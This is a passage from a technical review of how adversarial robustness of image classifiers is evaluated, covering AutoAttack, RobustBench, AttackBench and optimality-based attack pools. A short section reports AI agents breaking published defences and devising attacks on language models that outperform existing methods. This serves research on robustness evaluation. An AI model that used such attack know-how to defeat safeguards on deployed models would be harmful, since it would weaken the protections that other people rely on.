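The adaptive attack may not have found any weakness specific to ADAPT. It removed about 13% of ADAPT's robust accuracy on new classes. In a separate test on ten of the datasets, AutoAttack also removed about 13% from both ADAPT and APT. The decoys may have added little to what a good general-purpose attack would find.

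### Attacks built by AI agents

AI agents have started to design adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that people would always have to do this by hand. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents 51 implementations of published defences and counted a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy without an attack. The best agent in the March 2025 version broke 21% of them. A later version reports 37% for several agents combined, and 87% for a set of defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

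Those results come from 2025 models, and current agents can probably do much better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Language models are a different target from image classifiers, but inventing and testing an attack is similar work for both.

Using agents could answer much of the objection about uneven effort, because an evaluator could give the same agent the same time and computing budget for every classifier. Effort would then not depend on anyone's reputation or curiosity. But the gap between 37% and 87% shows how agents could introduce new unfairness. In the March 2025 tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, so a ranking based on those agents would have favoured classifiers with outdated code.

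## Benchmarks that apply one pool of attacks to every classifier

The organisers of a shared benchmark choose a pool of attacks in advance and run it on every classifier entered. This equalises the effort spent attacking each classifier, but the adversarial distance found may still exceed the true minimum by more for some classifiers than for others.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, the standard pool for image classifiers. Two of the attacks are versions of APGD. The first uses cross-entropy and accepts any wrong label, and the second uses the DLR loss and targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. FAB also targets nine classes. Square Attack tries random changes to the image, without using gradients, and keeps those that bring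 the image closer to a wrong label.

The attacks run in sequence, each only on images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robustly classified if it survives all four. Testing such an image takes at least 8,800 queries, 5,000 of them in Square Attack.

Users have nothing to tune, because Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance for all datasets, networks and norms. The main obstacle to this was PGD's step size, since a value that suits one network can fail on another. APGD starts with steps twice as long as the allowed perturbation and can halve them at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves them if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, and then resumes from the best point so far. An evaluator therefore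 can't weaken the attack by choosing steps that are too short, as the developers of the diverse ensemble did.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, and by more than ten points for 13. It was 0.03 points higher for the remaining network, which its developers had tested with 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein also ran nine AutoAttack tests on six randomised networks, some of them at two perturbation sizes, and robust accuracy was lower than published in all nine.

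The table shows robust accuracy under each attack for five CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity size of about 8/255. It lists two of the defences under their developers' names.

| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
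| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Chan and others | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Zhang and Xu's defence ranks first on the published figures or with cross-entropy APGD alone, but below plain PGD training with all four attacks together. With FAB alone, k-winners-take-all would have ranked first, because FAB found no adversarial examples for that network. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable single attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while each of the other three was at least 58 points behind on at least one network.

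### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard. It ranks classifiers separately for each dataset and norm, at one perturbation size: 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. Developers must publish a paper and share the trained network, which the organisers then test. A developer who runs AutoAttack without sharing the network can get a temporary entry, marked as unverified.

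The leaderboard excludes classifiers on which standard attacks tend to fail. An entry must have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same output every time for the same image, and classify without solving an optimisation problem for each image. These rules exclude thermometer encoding and random resizing, among others. They make the ranking more reliable, but they also keep out randomised classifiers that are robust. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard and say they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded types.

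Anyone can challenge AutoAttack's score by submitting results from another attack, including an adaptive one, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy found by any evaluation. To help identify classifiers that may need this extra testing, AutoAttack raises a warning when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks have finished. If the gradients are informative, an attack that doesn't use them should rarely lower accuracy that much further.

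In the 2021 version of the paper, only k-winners-take-all triggered the warning. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced robust accuracy to 0.16% on a network with the same defence. AutoAttack corrected most of the exaggeration in the published figure but still overstated this network's robustness by far more than it seems to for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

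The column of lowest known results brings back some of the unevenness that a fixed pool was meant to remove, because outside attackers choose which entries to examine. In 2021, the developers of the top three CIFAR-10 networks had run an additional attack on their own networks. It lowered their scores by 0.01 to 0.06 points, too little to change their order.

### The leaderboard in 2026

A larger difference has since appeared at the top. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network in l-infinity, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the list that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the *RobustBench* software, MeanSparse ranks second with 73.10%, behind a network with 73.71%.

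The list appears to use the lowest known results, since it gives the 2021 leader 66.56% instead of AutoAttack's 66.58%. An attack from outside AutoAttack therefore probably lowered MeanSparse's figure and moved it out of first place. Demoting MeanSparse for this would be fair if someone also tried the attack on the new leader.

The leaderboard has become a record of older work. Bunzel's July 2026 study covers the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, 98 of them for l-infinity on CIFAR-10, and the newest of those 98 dates from 2024. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked the leaderboard's code in August 2025, the last update was from that March. Developers of newer defences can still run AutoAttack themselves, but their results then lack the independent test that the leaderboard was set up to provide.

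### Training against attacks in the pool

The rules allow developers to train a classifier with one of AutoAttack's attacks or losses, and most already do something close to it. Croce and colleagues found that the best entries were variants of PGD adversarial training, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved forms of PGD. The researchers invite outside attacks partly because they worry that new defences will adapt to AutoAttack.

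MMA training increases distances estimated with PGD, and its results show how a varied pool of attacks can limit the bias. The table compares an MMA-trained network with the network that Wong and colleagues trained using FGSM from random starts, again at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA training | 47.2% | 50.1% | 41.4% |
| FGSM from random starts | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% |

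The MMA-trained network leads by more than four points under cross-entropy APGD, which is closely related to the attack used to train it, but trails by almost two points under the full pool. The cross-entropy loss therefore overstated this network's robustness much more than the other network's. The DLR loss and FAB each corrected nearly all of that difference. The table doesn't show which training method is better, because the networks have different architectures.

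If a developer also trained against the DLR loss, only FAB and Square Attack would be left to find the adversarial examples that the other attacks missed. FAB also follows gradients, so the same training might weaken it. Square Attack is more independent but much weaker on most CIFAR-10 networks. On the PGD-trained network, it gave a robust accuracy nine points higher than the full pool did.

If the gradient attacks failed on many images, Square Attack would probably succeed on some of them and trigger the warning. A smaller failure could go unnoticed, because images on which gradient attacks narrowly fail are likely to be hard for Square Attack too. Developers can also adapt to the pool without training on it, by training many versions of a network and publishing the one that scores best under AutoAttack.

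The few checks available suggest the effect on leading entries has usually been small. The extra attack on the top networks of 2021 changed their scores by hundredths of a point, but it also relied on gradients and might share AutoAttack's weaknesses. A more direct test would be to train matched networks with and without the DLR loss and compare them using exact margins or an attack unlike any in the pool.

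Bias can also work against a well-known classifier, which may look less robust than a new one partly because researchers developed their attacks on it. For years, researchers tested new l-infinity attacks on the same two public defences, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks overfitted to them. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the best two attacks ever submitted differed by only 0.03 points.

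### Equal query budgets in AttackBench

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every classifier, but it doesn't show whether those attacks are the best available. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to compare attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. They limited every attack to 2,000 queries per image.

To enforce the limit without rewriting the attacks, they put each network inside a program that counts forward and backward passes. Once an attack has used up its queries, the program returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but can't make progress. Taking the smallest distance for each image across all the attacks gives the pool's robustness curve, and the score of a single attack depends on how close its own curve comes to the pool's:

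optimality = (accuracy × ε₀ − attack's area) / (accuracy × ε₀ − pool's area).

Here accuracy is the network's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest size at which the pool's curve reaches zero, and both areas are measured under the curves from zero to ε₀. Suppose the pool finds distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on three correctly classified images. Then ε₀ is 1.5 and the pool's area is 1.0. An attack that finds 0.9 instead of 0.5 on the first image has an area of about 1.13, so its optimality is (1.5 − 1.13)/(1.5 − 1.0), or about 73%.

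Optimality compares an attack with the pool, not with the margin. If the true margins in the example were 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, every distance in the pool would be 25% too large, but an attack that matched the pool would still score 100%. Such an attack would also score 100% on a classifier that had learned to resist every attack in the pool. High optimality on two classifiers therefore doesn't show that their excesses are equal.

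No attack averaged a score of 100% across the networks. Targeted APGD had the highest average in l-infinity, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The best attacks in l1 and l2 on CIFAR-10 reached only about 93%, so combining several attacks can help more there.

The choice of software often mattered more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 in l1, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The toolbox version ran five random starts by default instead of one, which used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet in l-infinity, a version of APGD with the DLR loss scored 97.0%, while one with cross-entropy scored 39.1%.

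Cinà and colleagues also reported five programming errors and described three of them. The original code for Brendel and Bethge's attack crashes if any image in a batch lacks an adversarial starting point. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can look for a class that doesn't exist, and the l0 version of FMN in Foolbox can read past the end of its data. A poor default setting can distort a comparison more than a crash, which an evaluator will notice, because the attack still returns distances that are valid but too large.

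An attack's usefulness can depend heavily on the test. Brendel and Bethge's attack was the most valuable member of Marro and Lombardi's MNIST pool, but the Foolbox version ranked among the worst attacks in AttackBench, where it found adversarial examples for only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images with no limit on the perturbation. A pool selected using AttackBench's scores would have excluded it.

### Choosing a pool under a budget

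In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the optimality score to choose combinations of attacks. Their method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead. It starts with an empty pool and repeatedly gives more queries to one attack run, choosing the addition with the largest

(rise in mean optimality) / (queries added).

For example, a rise of 0.6 points for 300 queries ranks above a rise of 1.0 point for 1,000. A run can be an attack's ordinary version, a restart, or a version aimed at one wrong class. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries. The method stops when the budget runs out or no further run improves the score. It may miss a pair of attacks that work well only together.

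Scionis and colleagues used 20 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They chose the pools on 17 classifiers and tested them on the other 13. For each norm they recorded the pool at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the previous one. Mean optimality on the held-out classifiers stayed within 0.4 points of its value on the first 17, so the selection had not noticeably overfitted.

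However, nine of the 13 held-out classifiers came from developers who also had a classifier among the 17 used to choose the pools. The test is therefore good evidence that the pools carry over to more classifiers of the same kinds, but much weaker evidence that they carry over to a defence built on a new idea.

### Results against AutoAttack

AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes for each classifier and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query pools on the 13 held-out classifiers. The last two columns use robust accuracy at AutoAttack's standard perturbation size. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

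| Norm | AutoAttack, mean optimality | New pool, mean optimality | New pool at least as good on optimality | New pool at least as good on robust accuracy | Mean robust accuracy, new pool minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| l2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

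The new pools are clearly better than AutoAttack in l2. On one ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new pool. Even with 4,000 queries, the l2 pool reduced robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on every held-out classifier. Results in l1 were mixed, with the pool matching or beating AutoAttack on 7 of 13 classifiers at 8,000 queries and on 10 at 12,000.

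In l-infinity, the norm that most published comparisons use, AutoAttack kept a lead of 0.2 points in robust accuracy, or two images in 1,000. The lead reached nine images on one ImageNet classifier. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, averaging between 192 and 6,691 per image depending on the classifier, because it stops on an image once it finds an adversarial example.

The optimality columns measure distance from a reference curve that Scionis and colleagues built from their own attacks, without AutoAttack. This favours the new pools somewhat, and AutoAttack's curve has an added error because it joins ten points with straight lines. The robust accuracy columns favour AutoAttack, which uses all its computation on the perturbation size being compared, while the greedy method targets the whole curve.

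An evaluator doesn't have to choose between them, because AutoAttack's adversarial examples also have distances and can be added to the pool's results.

### Changes of rank

A classifier's rank depended strongly on the perturbation size. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 perturbation size on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places. With l-infinity perturbations on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some movement is expected because the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy at very small sizes, and a few images can determine the ranking at very large ones.

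Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index, which avoids choosing a size by scoring the whole curve. For each image, they take the largest adversarial distance that any classifier in the comparison achieved. These distances describe an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each image as the best real classifier for that image. The score is the area under a real classifier's curve divided by the area under the imaginary classifier's curve.

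Suppose classifier A has distances of 1 and 4 on two images, and classifier B has 2 and 2. The imaginary classifier has distances of 2 and 4, with a mean of 3, so A scores 2.5/3 = 83% and B scores 2/3 = 67%. Each classifier's area is its mean adversarial distance, counting misclassified images as zero. Every area is divided by the same number, so the score ranks classifiers in the same order as the mean distance.

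It also shares the mean's weakness. If the attacks overestimate A's second distance as 7 instead of 4, A's score rises to 89% and B's falls to 44%, although B has not changed.

Averaging over all perturbation sizes can change which classifier ranks first. At 8/255 in l-infinity on CIFAR-10, one classifier had a robust accuracy of 66.7%, behind two others with about 67.8%. Yet its defence score of 87.7% was the highest, four points ahead of both, so it must have done better than them at other sizes.

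The choice of norm affected the ranking even more. The table shows the ranks of four CIFAR-10 classifiers among the 20, by defence score with 12,000 queries.

| Norm used in training | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| l1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| l2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| l-infinity | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |

Each classifier ranks first in the norm used to train it. Exact margins could produce the same pattern, as they could for Garaev and colleagues' two networks.

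Comparing query budgets in l0 gives better evidence that the excess is uneven. With 4,000 queries, the pool's optimality was 91.1% and 92.5% on the two classifiers trained against l0 perturbations, and at least 95.8% on the other 28. The 4,000-query pool therefore overestimated the robustness of the two l0-trained classifiers more than that of the others. One of the two ranked third in l0 at 4,000 queries and fell to fourth at 8,000. With 12,000 queries, the pool's optimality was still lowest on these two, but the gap had shrunk to less than a percentage point.

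The other norms show no comparable pattern. The l0 result could also mean that these classifiers are harder to attack in l0. Either way, the estimates were not equally good for every classifier, even though each received the same 4,000 queries.

### Rejecting a candidate early

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new candidate with an established classifier that has already faced the 12,000-query pool. The evaluator first attacks the candidate with 4,000 queries. If the candidate's curve is already below the established classifier's at every size, they argue, more queries cannot reverse the result, so the evaluator can reject the candidate.

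The argument is right about the candidate, because its larger pools extend the smaller one and more queries can only lower its curve. But the established classifier's curve is also an upper estimate, which more search could lower. In the example with invented numbers, the first two attacks gave classifier A a distance of 1.40 and classifier B a distance of 1.25, although B had the larger margin. If A were the established classifier, this rule would reject B, and a third attack would later show that B should have ranked first.

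The paper's own results include a small example of this. Its established classifier had an l-infinity robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255 after 12,000 queries, but AutoAttack reduced it to 66.5% on the same images. The difference is harmless here because the candidate had only 36.0%, but it could matter between two leading entries a few tenths of a point apart.

The rejection therefore holds only for the current estimate of the established classifier's robustness. It is still useful because the candidate did worse even though the search for attacks against it was weaker. The evaluator should keep the rejected candidate's distances and repeat the comparison whenever someone lowers the established classifier's curve. Only a certified lower bound for the established classifier would make the rejection permanent.

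### What can still favour a classifier

Using one pool of attacks prevents evaluators from choosing different attacks for each classifier, but the organisers' choices still favour some entries. A leaderboard limited to l-infinity attacks favours classifiers trained against them, and one fixed at a perturbation size of 8/255 favours classifiers trained for that size. RobustBench is open about the norm and keeps separate rankings that match the perturbations used in training. It has no l0 or l1 ranking, so classifiers get no credit for robustness under those norms.

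Choosing the pool by optimality makes it depend on the reference classifiers. The greedy method maximises an average over 17 networks, so it may leave out an attack that is essential for testing one unusual defence but adds little elsewhere. A developer whose defence resembles none of the 17 could unintentionally benefit from such an omission.

The reference classifiers also reflect how people usually train classifiers. In l-infinity, 7,500 of the pool's 12,000 queries go to variants of APGD, the attack family closest to the attack used in most adversarial training. This is reasonable if APGD is the strongest choice, but it leaves fewer queries for attacks that might fail in different cases.

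The l0 results suggest that a query limit favours classifiers that take longer to attack. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 12,000 queries increased mean optimality on the held-out classifiers by 1.1 points in l1 and 0.3 in l-infinity, so a limit that is adequate in one norm may be too low in another. Publishing the distances at several query limits would show readers which classifiers' estimates were still falling when the search stopped.

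Every attack in the 2026 pools uses gradients, which is the pools' most serious gap. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pools can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients, and AttackBench also leaves gradient-free attacks to future work. Against the k-winners-take-all defence, the best single gradient attack in AutoAttack left robust accuracy 12 points higher than the gradient-free Square Attack did.

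Omitting Square Attack can also favour ordinary networks. It matched or beat the other three attacks on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. On a PGD-trained network, it reduced accuracy under attack to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for the best gradient attack. Scionis and colleagues could add Square Attack without changing how they combine distances if they first converted it from a fixed-budget attack into one that returns a distance.
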